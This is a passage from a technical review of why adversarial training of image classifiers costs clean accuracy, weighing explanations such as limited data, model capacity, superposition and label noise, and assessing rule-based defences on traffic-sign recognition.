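Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, also argue against demanding too much constancy. They identified CIFAR-10 training images that a network classified correctly but could be made to misclassify with a perturbation of only 0.8/255. Reducing the training perturbation for these images from 8/255 to 0.8/255 or to zero barely changed the network's final robustness but did affect its clean accuracy. Doing the same for all the other images made the network much less robust. At least part of the clean accuracy lost by using one perturbation size for every image therefore seems to bring no gain in robustness.

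Wang and colleagues propose that a network's internal representation of an image should change in proportion to the perturbation, as long as the final label stays the same. They report that a training method based on this idea improves the balance between clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, compared with four standard methods and 14 more recent ones. The images they singled out lie close to the network's decision boundary, which may be far from where the true label changes, so the experiment is better evidence of a fault in training than of a conflict in the data.

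## Do limited data, model size or training methods cause the trade-off?

Even if a classifier can have both high clean and high robust accuracy on photographs, networks may fail to learn it because they have too few training images, too few parameters or an unsuitable training method. The evidence is strongest for a shortage of data. On CIFAR-10, adding half a million unlabeled images reduced the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training from 7.9 points to 4.6. Larger networks help on some datasets. The training methods proposed in 2026 recover little of the lost accuracy, and one of them looks much worse under a stronger attack.

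### How many examples robust learning needs

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, analysed a task with two equally likely labels, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input is a list of d numbers drawn from

$$x\sim\mathcal N(y\,\theta^*,\sigma^2 I).$$

The class pattern θ\* has d entries and an ℓ2 length of √d, as it would if every entry were +1 or −1. An input is this pattern, or its negative, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every entry. The learner must estimate θ\* from labelled examples.

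Suppose d is 10,000 and σ is 5. Multiplying a single training example by its label gives an estimate w, which is the true pattern plus noise five times its size. The classifier predicts the sign of the sum of wᵢxᵢ. On new inputs, this sum times the correct label averages about 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so one training example gives a clean accuracy above 99.9%. The noise in w barely lowers accuracy because it mostly cancels out over 10,000 entries.

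An attacker can stop the noise in w from cancelling. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, the attacker shifts every input value by 0.5 against the sign of the matching entry of w. This lowers the score by about 20,300, half the sum of the entries' absolute values, so the classifier is almost always wrong. Averaging 25 examples reduces the noise in w to a standard deviation of 1. The same attack then lowers the score by only 5,800. The score stays about six standard deviations above zero, so robust accuracy is close to 100%.

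Schmidt and colleagues proved that this need for more examples doesn't depend on the learning method. If σ is of order d^¼, one example is enough for high clean accuracy, but the number n needed for high robust accuracy lies between two limits:

$$\frac{c}{\log d}\;\le\;\frac{n}{\varepsilon^2\sqrt d}\;\le\;c'.$$

Here c and c′ are constants. At a fixed budget, robust learning therefore needs roughly √d times as many examples as ordinary learning. The proof of the lower limit relies on the fact that a few noisy examples give little information about θ\*. If the best estimate of every entry of θ\* is smaller than ε, the attacker can subtract this estimate from positive inputs and add it to negative ones. The two classes then look identical to anyone who has seen only those examples, so no classifier learned from them can beat guessing.

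This result explains low robust accuracy better than it explains lost clean accuracy. In the example, averaging 25 training examples gives higher clean and robust accuracy than using just one, so the learner doesn't have to give up either for the other. But the result does fit what Schmidt and colleagues saw on CIFAR-10. An adversarially trained network fitted the training images almost perfectly under attack, but its accuracy on test images was only 47% under attack, compared with 87% without one. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, clean accuracy stopped improving at a much smaller training set size than robust accuracy did.

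### When correct examples do harm

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) showed how a shortage of data can also reduce clean accuracy. Its example is a linear function of three inputs with no noise in the labels. A learner with too little data to determine the weights chooses the smallest weights that fit the data.

Suppose the true weights are (1, 0, 1), and the average squares of the first and second inputs are 1 and 10. The learner sees one example, (0, 0, 1), with the correct label 1. The smallest weights that fit it are (0, 0, 1). Only the first weight is wrong, and the average squared error is 1.

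The learner then receives a second example, (1, 1, 0), also with its correct label of 1. The smallest weights that fit both examples are (½, ½, 1). These weights divide the effect equally between the first two inputs, although it all comes from the first. The first two weights are now each wrong by ½, so the average squared error is ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 10 = 2.75. Adding a correctly labelled example nearly tripled the error because it made the second weight wrong, and the second input varies most.

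Adversarial training likewise adds perturbed copies of the training images with correct labels. Fitting them restricts the network near each training image but leaves many possible functions elsewhere, and training may then produce a worse one than before. If this is the cause, the drop in accuracy should disappear once there is enough data to determine the function. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the drop in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 shrank as they added labelled images. They suggest that it could vanish with unlimited data, but this suggestion extrapolates well beyond the dataset.

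Their remedy is robust self-training, a method that earlier researchers had proposed for improving robustness:

1. Train an ordinary model on the labelled images.
2. Use it to label a large collection of unlabelled images.
3. Train a robust model on both sets, with a loss on clean images as well as perturbed ones.

Among the weights that satisfy the constraints, the linear version chooses those whose predictions on unlabelled inputs are closest to the ordinary model's. In the example, this gives (10/11, 1/11, 1), with an average squared error of 0.09. The unlabelled inputs show that the second input varies more, so the learner avoids a large mistake there.

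Raghunathan and colleagues proved that, for noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, self-training never has a higher clean error than the ordinary model, and its robust error equals its clean error. Self-training moves from the ordinary solution to the nearest one that satisfies every constraint. The true weights also satisfy every constraint, so this move can't increase the distance from them.

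There is no such proof for neural networks, but the method helped them too. The table shows results for WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 and 20 steps of PGD.

| Training | Unlabelled images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary self-training | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial | none | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial self-training | 500,000 | 91.8% | 58.5% |
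| TRADES | none | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| TRADES with self-training | 500,000 | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The extra images raised clean and robust accuracy for both robust methods. They also helped the ordinary network, so the losses here are measured against an ordinary network trained on the same images. The extra images cut the loss in clean accuracy from 7.9 to 4.6 points for adversarial training and from 11.2 to 6.7 for TRADES. Limited data therefore seems to cause a substantial part of the trade-off on CIFAR-10, though the experiment doesn't show whether more images would remove the rest.

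The ordinary model's labels matter as well as the images. A method that used the unlabelled images only to make predictions stable under perturbation reached 56.5% accuracy under attack but just 83.2% on clean images.

There was no trade-off for rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of about a tenth of the image. Training on the worst of ten random changes of this kind raised clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0% and accuracy under attack from 0.2% to 73.9%. Self-training raised both further, to 95.8% and 75.1%.

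Images from a generative model can replace collected ones. The 94-layer network of Bartoldson and colleagues relied on them heavily, but its size also contributed. Two results with WideResNet-28-10 allow a closer comparison. With a million generated images, the method that Pang and colleagues built on reached 85.97% clean accuracy and 60.73% under AutoAttack. Wang and colleagues trained the same design with TRADES and no extra images, and got 85.35% and 51.88%. The training recipes differ in other ways, but the results suggest that the generated images raised robust accuracy much more than clean accuracy.

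Adding data may not reduce the trade-off at every dataset size. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) compares weak and strong attackers in simple theoretical models. As Raghunathan and colleagues summarise the results, under a weak attacker the gap in clean error between robust and ordinary training first grows with the dataset and then shrinks to nothing. Under a strong attacker, whose perturbations can change the true label, a gap remains even with unlimited data. The experiments behind these curves were simulations, so they don't establish where CIFAR-10 lies on them. Still, a gap that widens as a dataset grows is only weak evidence against the idea that limited data causes the trade-off.

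### Does robustness need a more complex model?

A network might also lack the capacity to be both accurate and robust, however many images it trains on. In *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed tasks for which simple classifiers can't be robust but more complex ones can, in some cases only if they are exponentially more complex. The simple classifiers have a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, although the tasks themselves don't force one.

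Another task from Schmidt and colleagues shows how this can happen. Every input value is +1 or −1 and matches the class pattern slightly more often than not, say 60% of the time. With 10,000 values, a linear classifier that counts matches is almost always right on clean inputs, because matches outnumber mismatches by about 2,000. An attacker with a budget of 0.4 can lower this difference by 4,000 and reverse the answer. A classifier that first rounds every value to +1 or −1, a simple step that no linear classifier can imitate, removes the perturbation completely and stays accurate for any budget below 1.

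MNIST resembles this task because most of its pixels are nearly black or white. When Schmidt and colleagues replaced a network's first layer with a fixed thresholding layer, the network needed far fewer training images to become robust. The same change made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, where pixel values between the extremes carry information.

If limited model size causes the trade-off, larger networks should lose less clean accuracy. In Hou and Liu's experiments, the larger WideResNet-28-10 lost about 2 points less than ResNet-18 at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but about 1 point more on Tiny-ImageNet.

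Raghunathan and colleagues doubt that capacity is the main limit, since large networks can memorise even random labels. Schmidt and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network also had enough capacity to classify its training images correctly under attack. Neither observation rules out capacity as the main limit, because a network may be able to memorise robust answers for 50,000 images without being able to represent a rule that works for all photographs.

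Qian, Kalimeris and colleagues (2020) found in *Robustness from Simple Classifiers* that classifiers with fewer output classes were less vulnerable, and that splitting one classifier into several yes-or-no classifiers increased robustness. This seems to contradict Nakkiran, but "simple" here refers to the number of classes, whereas Nakkiran means the complexity of the function. A set of yes-or-no classifiers may contain more parameters in total than the network it replaces. Qian and colleagues also found that more detailed labels can raise clean accuracy and reduce robustness, so part of the trade-off may depend on how finely a task divides its classes.

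### The number of parameters needed for a smooth fit

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, gave the capacity argument a number. They considered models that fit their training data more closely than the noise in the labels should allow, which means that the models have memorised some noise. With n examples, d values per input and p parameters, the Lipschitz constant of such a model must satisfy, up to logarithmic factors,

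$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\gtrsim\;\gamma\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

where γ measures how far the training error is below the noise level. A smooth fit, with a constant that doesn't grow with the data, needs about nd parameters, while about n are enough to fit the data at all.

The proof uses the fact that a fixed smooth function barely varies across random high-dimensional inputs. If the function has Lipschitz constant L, its chance of matching the noise in n labels is therefore only about exp(−γ²nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) distinguishable functions, so for one of them to match the noise, p must be at least about γ²nd/L². Rearranging this gives the formula above.

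For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, nd is about 154 million. ResNet-18 has 11 million parameters, so nd/p is about 14 and its square root is 3.7. A network with 154 million parameters would reduce the square root to 1. These figures give a rough scale but are of little use for predicting how a particular network behaves, because the formula leaves out constants and logarithms.

The law also leaves much of the trade-off unexplained. It applies only to models that memorise label noise. It gives a necessary condition on the number of parameters, not a sufficient one, and it concerns how models fit the training data rather than their accuracy on new images. A large Lipschitz constant somewhere in the input space doesn't prove that a model is fragile near real photographs.

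Bubeck and Sellke's theorem also assumes isoperimetry, meaning that any smooth function is nearly constant over most of the data. Real images fall into distinct groups and may not satisfy this, although the theorem does allow some mixtures of distributions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) removes the assumption, and *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) relaxes it and covers models with several outputs. Without isoperimetry, the guarantee can become very weak. *Does Order Matter* (2026) reports a lower bound for general bounded data that grows as n^(1/d), where n is the number of training examples and d is the input dimension. For CIFAR-10, 50,000 to the power 1/3,072 is 1.004, so the size of the dataset has almost no effect on that bound.

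### Superposition

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, connect capacity to how a network stores the features it has learned. A layer with m units has only m perpendicular directions. If most features, such as fur or wheels, are absent from most images, the layer can represent many more than m features by using directions that overlap slightly, which is called superposition. Few features are active together on ordinary inputs, so the overlaps cause little interference.

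An attacker can activate many overlapping features at once. Suppose 50 features each overlap with the direction for "wheel" by 0.1. Activating each at a strength of 0.2 adds 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1 to the wheel signal, as if the image contained a wheel. Gorton and Lewis argue that adversarial training reduces these overlaps, so the model can represent fewer features and its clean accuracy falls.

They tested the link between superposition and vulnerability in small models that compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer increased superposition and generally made the models more vulnerable, except when the models arranged features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition, leaving fewer features per dimension. In the models they compared directly, average interference was about twice as high without adversarial training. So superposition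 and vulnerability affected each other, at least in these models.

Evidence from real networks is indirect because nobody can control or exactly measure superposition in them. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which try to reconstruct a layer's activity from a small number of features. The reconstructions were more accurate for ResNet-18 networks that had undergone stronger adversarial training. This fits the superposition account, but it also fits the older account about non-robust features, because a network that drops fragile features has fewer left to represent, whether or not overlap made them fragile.

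The amount of superposition also doesn't fully explain robustness in the small models, since the robust ones were often more robust than their level of superposition predicted. The proposed link to clean accuracy remains an inference. A direct test would measure whether networks with more room for separate features lose less clean accuracy when trained to be robust.

### Noisy labels

Adversarial training may make label noise more harmful. It requires the network to give the original label with full confidence to every perturbed version of an image, even if the original image was ambiguous. Wang and colleagues describe a method, TE, whose designers argue that networks memorise such images, which makes the decision boundary needlessly complicated. Another method, ADR, replaces the fixed labels with probabilities spread across the classes.

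In the CIFAR-100 results that Wang and colleagues collected for ResNet-18, basic adversarial training, which they ran themselves, reached 56.56% clean accuracy and 25.02% under AutoAttack. TE reached 56.45% and 26.30%, and ADR reached 56.54% and 26.42%. Both methods were slightly more robust than basic adversarial training, with no gain in clean accuracy. Hou and Liu's ResNet-18 with standard training reached 75.42% on the same dataset, so TE and ADR recover almost none of the lost clean accuracy. The trade-off doesn't require label noise either, because it occurs in Raghunathan and colleagues' example, where every label is exact.

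### Separate settings for clean and attacked images

Batch normalisation, a standard component of image networks, rescales each channel using its mean and variance over a batch of images. Adversarial images can have different statistics from clean ones, so shared statistics may suit neither. The AdvProp training method keeps separate statistics for each. With this change, training on adversarial images raised clean accuracy instead of lowering it. However, the network uses the clean statistics to make its predictions, and the gain in accuracy doesn't show that it can withstand attacks when using them.

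The Threat Conditional Network of Hou and Liu extends this idea to a range of budgets. A small additional network converts the budget into a scale and a shift for each channel, while all other weights stay the same. With the budget input set to 0, the ResNet-18 version is highly accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images but scores only 11.68% under PGD at 8/255. Setting the input to 8/255 makes it far more robust but lowers its clean accuracy. Almost the same weights can give very different balances, but neither setting achieves both high clean accuracy and high robustness.

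Its advantage over ordinary adversarial training also depends on the attack:

| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | PGD at 8/255 | AutoAttack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training at 4/255 | 88.51% | 36.57% | 26.78% |
| Adversarial training at 8/255 | 84.07% | 43.10% | 31.29% |
| Threat Conditional Network, input 8/255 | 87.44% | 45.16% | 25.28% |

Under PGD, the network seems to improve the trade-off, but under AutoAttack, ordinary adversarial training at 4/255 beats it on both accuracy and robustness. The wider version does even worse at 8/255, scoring 24.47% under AutoAttack compared with 37.51% for ordinary adversarial training. Hou and Liu's AutoAttack results at 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 contradict their claim that the network matches or surpasses the best baseline at every budget under all three attacks they tried. The large drop from PGD to AutoAttack suggests that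 the design makes PGD less effective without making the network correspondingly more robust.

### Conflicting updates

Clean and attacked images can also pull the same weights in different directions. Let g_clean and g_adv be the gradients of the two losses with respect to the weights, and let η be a small step size. An update that reduces the adversarial loss changes the clean loss by about

$$-\eta\;g_{\text{clean}}\cdot g_{\text{adv}}.$$

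A training update that improves robustness also improves clean performance if the gradients of the robust and clean losses point in broadly similar directions, but worsens it if the angle between them exceeds 90 degrees.

*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* examined which parameters have the largest adversarial gradients, though large gradients need not conflict with the gradients from clean images. In ViT-B, an image transformer, 5% of the parameters accounted for 67.7% of the total gradient size during adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Its method, SAFT, identifies these parameters in one pass through the training data and then updates only them. Freezing the rest is meant to preserve what the network learned from ordinary training.

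SAFT did better than LoRA, a common method that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. On ViT-B, its clean accuracy was 3.04 points higher and its accuracy under PGD was 2.83 points higher. It was also more robust to each of four attacks than training all the weights. All these comparisons are between adversarially trained models, so they show an improvement in training but not how much of the vanilla model's accuracy SAFT recovers.

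The selected parameters matter for clean accuracy as well as robustness. Setting the top 5% to zero in an adversarially trained model reduced accuracy under PGD from 43.60% to 3.70% and clean accuracy from 85.04% to 29.82%. Setting a random 5% to zero lowered each by only about 3 or 4 points. Clean and robust classification seem to depend heavily on the same parameters, so they can conflict, and it is hard to avoid this by freezing the other parameters.

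### Robust Alignment

Wang and colleagues' experiment on images near the decision boundary led to a training method, RAAT, which has two parts. The first gives these images smaller perturbations than the rest. The second takes two altered versions of an image, such as different crops, attacks both, and blends the attacked versions. It then trains the network to match its prediction for the blend to the same blend of its predictions for the unattacked versions. The blending is meant to make the network respond in proportion to perturbations, as Wang and colleagues argue it should.

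Wang and colleagues show theoretically that, in the Gaussian task of Schmidt and colleagues, about √d unlabelled examples can close the gap between ordinary and robust learning. The theorem assumes independent examples, but RAAT creates its additional images by altering the training images, so they are not independent.

The table gives averages over three runs with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Cons-AT is an earlier method that trains the model to make consistent predictions for two attacked versions of the same picture.

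| Training | Clean accuracy | 100-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 82.92% | 50.34% | 46.74% |
| TRADES | 79.67% | 51.88% | 47.62% |
| Cons-AT | 83.42% | 51.68% | 47.72% |
| RAAT | 83.69% | 53.50% | 47.94% |

RAAT has the best result in every column, but its lead over Cons-AT shrinks from 1.8 points under PGD to 0.2 under AutoAttack. That 0.2-point lead and its 0.3-point lead in clean accuracy are both about the size of the variation between runs. With WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100, Cons-AT has 0.95 points more clean accuracy than RAAT and is only 0.07 points behind under AutoAttack.

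Wang and colleagues also added their method to ReBAT, a stronger training method from 2023. With a network similar to ResNet-18, both measures on CIFAR-10 improved modestly, with clean accuracy rising from 82.09% to 82.76% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 50.72% to 51.65%. None of the comparisons includes a vanilla network, but Hou and Liu's vanilla ResNet-18 reached 95.09% clean accuracy, more than 11 points above RAAT.

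Training made a much larger difference to the baselines. Basic adversarial training with the same network, dataset and budget scored 46.74% under AutoAttack in Wang's experiments and 31.29% in Hou and Liu's, with clean accuracies of 82.92% and 84.07%. Overfitting is one likely reason, since robust accuracy on test images can fall late in training. Wang and colleagues reported the saved version of each model that did best under PGD, whereas Hou and Liu trained for 200 passes through the data and don't mention selecting a version this way. A new method can therefore appear to improve the trade-off because its baseline was poorly trained.

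The table below sets each explanation against the evidence. Clean losses are at a budget of 8/255.

| Explanation | Prediction | Supporting result | Contrary result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few training images | The clean loss shrinks as data grow | 500,000 unlabelled images cut the loss on CIFAR-10 from 7.9 to 4.6 points | 4.6 points remain, and in some theoretical models the gap first grows |
| Too simple a model | Larger networks lose less clean accuracy | The wider network loses 2 points less on CIFAR-10 | It loses 1 point more on Tiny-ImageNet |
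| Too few parameters for a smooth fit | Small models can't fit noisy labels smoothly | Bubeck and Sellke's proof | The bound can nearly vanish without isoperimetry |
| Superposition | Robust networks have room for fewer features | Interventions in small models, and indirect evidence from ResNet-18 | Robust small models are often more robust than their superposition predicts |
| Label noise | Softer labels improve both accuracies | TE and ADR are over 1 point more robust on CIFAR-100 | Clean accuracy doesn't rise, and exact labels can also produce a loss |
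| Shared settings for clean and attacked images | Separate settings recover clean accuracy | AdvProp raises clean accuracy | The Threat Conditional Network's clean setting keeps only 11.68% under PGD |
| Conflicting updates | Freezing most weights protects clean accuracy | SAFT beats LoRA on both measures | The weights that matter most for robustness also matter for clean accuracy |
| Excessive perturbation near the boundary | Smaller perturbations there raise clean accuracy at no cost | Wang's experiment with boundary images | RAAT stays over 11 points below a vanilla network |

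## What could added knowledge change?

If a shortage of data or poor training causes much of the trade-off, people may be able to supply the knowledge that the network fails to learn. A driver doesn't need thousands of examples to know that a stop sign is a red octagon with the word STOP on it. Knowledge like this can't remove a trade-off that the data make unavoidable for every classifier, but it could reduce the number of examples a network needs or steer training away from fragile patterns.

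### Three ways to use a fact about stop signs

Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a stop sign so that an ordinary network classifies it as a speed limit sign. Stop signs are octagonal, and developers can use this fact when the system makes its prediction, as a step between the image and the class, or during training.

Gürel, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*, apply rules at prediction time. They combine a main classifier with auxiliary detectors, each of which recognises one attribute, such as an octagonal shape. Let o be 1 if the final answer is "stop sign" and 0 if it isn't. Let m be the main classifier's answer and s the octagon detector's, also 1 or 0. With a single rule, "an octagon means a stop sign", their formula reduces to

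$$P(o)\propto\exp\big(w_m\mathbf 1[o=m]+w_s\mathbf 1[s\Rightarrow o]\big).$$

The final answer breaks the rule only if the detector finds an octagon and o is 0. The weights w_m and w_s, learned from training data, determine how much the main classifier and the rule count. Suppose w_m is 2 and w_s is 3. If the attack fools the main classifier but the detector still finds the octagon, the probability of "stop sign" is e³/(e³ + e²), or 73%, so the system answers correctly. If the attack also hides the octagon from the detector, both values of o satisfy the rule, and the probability falls to 12%.

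With a layer of attributes, by contrast, the network first predicts the sign's shape, background colour and symbol, and a second step chooses the class from these predictions alone. If the second step picks the class that matches the most attributes, an attacker has to change two of the three to turn a stop sign into a 30 km/h limit, which is round and white with a number on it. But signs for 30 and 80 km/h differ only in the number, so one wrong attribute is enough to mistake one for the other.

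The third option is to add a penalty for breaking the rule to the training loss. For a network that outputs probabilities for both "stop sign" and "octagon", a simple version is

$$L+\lambda\,p_{\text{stop}}\,(1-p_{\text{octagon}}),$$

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. A network that gives "stop sign" a probability of 0.9 and "octagon" 0.2 has a penalty of 0.72λ. The penalty doesn't use the correct label, so developers can also apply it to unlabelled images. But a network can avoid the penalty by being consistently wrong, for example by classifying the altered stop sign as a round speed limit sign. And after training, nothing forces the network to obey the rule.

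Neuro-symbolic methods combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. *A Survey on Verification and Validation, Testing and Evaluations* (Renkhoff, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes a classification that covers three options: the network can turn raw data into symbols for a reasoning program, rules can guide the network's training, or rules can restrict its predictions.

### Rules don't escape an impossibility theorem

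A system with rules may contain many networks, but it still takes in an image and returns a label. If f₀ is the main classifier, f₁ to fₖ are the detectors and R is the step that applies the rules, the whole system is

$$F(x)=R\big(f_0(x),f_1(x),\dots,f_k(x)\big).$$

F is a single function of x, so a theorem about every classifier on a distribution also applies to F. In the earlier example of the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues, no classifier with 99% clean accuracy could exceed 19% robust accuracy. Adding detectors and rules can't raise that limit, because the detectors see the same altered input as the main classifier, and the rules are the same for every image, so they add no information about a particular one.

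Gürel and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the weighted average of their system's clean and robust accuracy approaches 100% as the number of detectors grows. They assume, in particular, that the detectors make independent errors and remain informative under attack. The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues rules out an unlimited supply of such detectors on their task, so the two results are compatible.

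Information that the attacker can't alter can make a system both accurate and robust. Suppose a car has a map that gives the correct sign 99% of the time, and the attacker can change the camera image but not the map. A system that relies on the map alone has 99% clean accuracy and 99% robust accuracy. This doesn't contradict the theorem either, since the system no longer depends only on inputs the attacker can change. The gain comes from a weaker threat model, and a vanilla classifier with the same map would also benefit.

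### Where rules could help

Knowledge can still determine which function a network learns. In the linear example of Raghunathan and colleagues, adding a correctly labelled training point increased the error because the learner wrongly gave weight to the second input. If the learner had known that this input was irrelevant, it would have learned exactly the right weights from the same two points, with zero error.

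The thresholding layer of Schmidt and colleagues is a practical example of added knowledge. It encodes the knowledge that pixels are essentially black or white, and it helped on MNIST, where this is true, but not on CIFAR-10.

Results on road signs also suggest a shortage of data. *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack* (2019) reports an experiment with an adversarially trained network on German traffic signs, at a budget of 8/255. Attacks succeeded much more often on test images that were far from their five nearest training images. A rule about shape might help, since a stop sign is still octagonal in unusual light. But the octagon detector also has to work in unusual light, and it may have the same shortage of examples.

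Rules could also help define when the true label changes, which a fixed pixel budget does badly. Altering the texture of a stop sign leaves it a stop sign, but a few strokes on a speed limit sign can turn a 3 into an 8 and change the limit. A rule that ties the class to the number would require a different answer when the number changes. The system would still need to read the number correctly, so the rule moves part of the problem to another detector.

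A strict rule can also reduce clean accuracy. If an octagon detector misses 5% of unaltered stop signs and the system never reports a stop sign without a detected octagon, the system will miss at least those 5%. With a weighted rule, the system can still report a stop sign when the detector misses the octagon, but a correct detector is also less able to override a main classifier that an attack has fooled.

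### Four meanings of "avoiding the trade-off"

Whether knowledge avoids the trade-off depends on which of these claims a study makes:

- The robust system has no less clean accuracy than a matched vanilla model.
- It has a better frontier of clean and robust accuracy than adversarial training.
- It has a higher weighted average of the two accuracies.
- Clean and robust accuracy don't conflict at all on the task.

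*New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) claims to release the trade-off without human knowledge, by adding dummy classes to the network. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, this raised the clean accuracy of basic adversarial training from 56.56% to 70.71%, and its accuracy under AutoAttack from 25.02% to 25.20%. The clean accuracy is clearly better, but it is still 4.7 points below that of Hou and Liu's vanilla ResNet-18. The gain in robustness shrinks from 3.9 points under ten-step PGD to 0.2 under AutoAttack, which is a stronger attack.

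The simple average of clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack rose by 7.2 points, nearly all of it from clean accuracy. Gürel and colleagues use a more general average, which they call weighted robust accuracy:

$$A=\pi\,\mathrm{Robust}+(1-\pi)\,\mathrm{Clean}.$$

Here π is the share of inputs that an attacker has altered. If the vanilla network gets every attacked CIFAR-100 image wrong, its weighted average accuracy is higher than that of basic adversarial training whenever π is below 43%, but higher than that of the version with dummy classes only when π is below 16%. The weighted average is useful to someone who knows how common attacks are. It can't show that a system has avoided the trade-off, because it can rise while accuracy on either clean or attacked inputs falls.

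The claim that robustness and accuracy do not conflict needs the strongest evidence, either a classifier that is the best possible on both or a proof about the whole distribution. A good result on road signs would not show whether they conflict on other photographs.

### A baseline with the same information

A system that learns from attribute labels has more supervision than one trained only on class labels, so the baseline should receive the attribute labels too. A suitable baseline is an adversarially trained network of the same total size that learns to predict the attributes as an extra task but has no rules connecting them to the class. If this network does as well as the full system, the benefit came from the labels or the extra parameters.

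The vanilla reference model should be given the same extra information, since this can improve ordinary training too, as unlabelled images did for Raghunathan and colleagues. Extra labels alone can also change the balance between standard and robust accuracy, as Qian and colleagues found with more detailed labels.

The amount of extra supervision varies between tasks. For road signs it can be very small, because a short table of each class's shape, colours and symbol supplies attribute labels for every image. For animals or household objects, people may have to mark the visible parts in each photograph.

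### Why road signs are a favourable test

Many studies of knowledge-based defences use the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which has 43 classes of sign. Unlike cats or birds, road signs have official designs in which shape, colour and symbol together identify the class, and these features are large and high in contrast. A sign therefore has the equivalent of the strong feature in the task of Tsipras and colleagues. Because this feature is almost always right, a classifier should have to give up little accuracy to be robust.

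However, shape and colour alone rarely identify a sign's class. Eight of the 43 classes are speed limits with the same round shape and red border. *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany* (2021) notes that overexposure can make small parts of a symbol seem to disappear. It suggests making classifiers rely more on the symbol's overall shape, perhaps through adversarial training.

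Adversarial training already does well on these signs without any rules. *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment* (Singh et al., 2019) compared it with ordinary training on four datasets, including Flower, a set of flower photographs. Perturbations were limited to 8/255 in ℓ∞, and the last column gives accuracy under 40-step PGD.

| Dataset | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, adversarial training | Attacked, adversarial training |
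|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.26% | 87.32% | 44.07% |
| SVHN | 95.66% | 92.84% | 50.12% |
| Flower | 93.91% | 92.64% | 69.85% |
| GTSRB | 99.43% | 98.36% | 87.49% |

Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 but by only 1.1 points on GTSRB. Even the vanilla GTSRB network kept 19.9% accuracy under attack, while the other vanilla networks fell to zero. The 1.1-point drop still matters because it nearly triples the error rate, from 0.57% to 1.64%.

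Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, found almost the same drop in clean accuracy at the same perturbation budget. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 98.57% to 97.59% and raised accuracy under attack from 21.05% to 83.24%. They had used augmentation to balance the number of training images in each class.

Sow, Lin and colleagues (2023) got much worse results with a ResNet-18 at the same budget in *Doubly Robust Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*. Basic adversarial training reached 88.13% clean accuracy, 59.65% under 20-step PGD and 57.83% under AutoAttack. On the most vulnerable 30% of classes, accuracy under PGD was only 27.03%. They kept the original imbalance of GTSRB, in which some classes have more than 2,000 images and others about 200. This may explain part of the difference from the other studies, but the networks and training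 schedules differed too, and they trained no vanilla network for comparison.

The loss of clean accuracy also depends on the threat model. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019) reports that clean accuracy on traffic signs was 98.69% without adversarial training, 98.72% after adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, 96.95% at 16/255 and only 65.63% at 32/255. The loss can also be larger when the attacker uses a visible patch. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) reports clean accuracy on 2,000 GTSRB test images of 97.9% for normal training without a defence and 93.2% for its certified method.

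To improve on the best of these adversarially trained networks on GTSRB at 8/255, a knowledge-based system needs to beat about 98.4% clean accuracy and 87.5% accuracy under 40-step PGD. If it beats only a network like Sow and colleagues', its lead may come from a weak baseline. Studies that use fewer classes or a different network need to train their own baseline just as carefully, because an easier version of the task could raise both accuracies without help from the rules.

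## Does combining several detectors with rules avoid the trade-off?

On German road signs, a system that adds attribute detectors and rules to an ordinary classifier kept 71.8% accuracy under an attack that reduced the classifier alone to 43.1%. It lost only 1.1 percentage points of clean accuracy, much less than adversarial training did in the same experiments. But the attack targeted only the classifier, and the theory behind the system assumes that its detectors fail independently. Later systems have robustness proofs that don't need this assumption. For one of them, the share of test inputs certified as robust was 1 to 49 percentage points higher than for earlier certified defences, depending on the dataset.

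### How KEMLP weighs its evidence

The road-sign system is KEMLP, the Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline of Gürel and colleagues. The previous section showed its simplest form, with a main classifier, one octagon detector and one rule. The full system has two kinds of rule. In a permissive rule, the detector's finding implies the class, as in "if the sign is an octagon, it is a stop sign". In a preventative rule, the class implies the finding, as in "if the sign is a stop sign, it must be an octagon".

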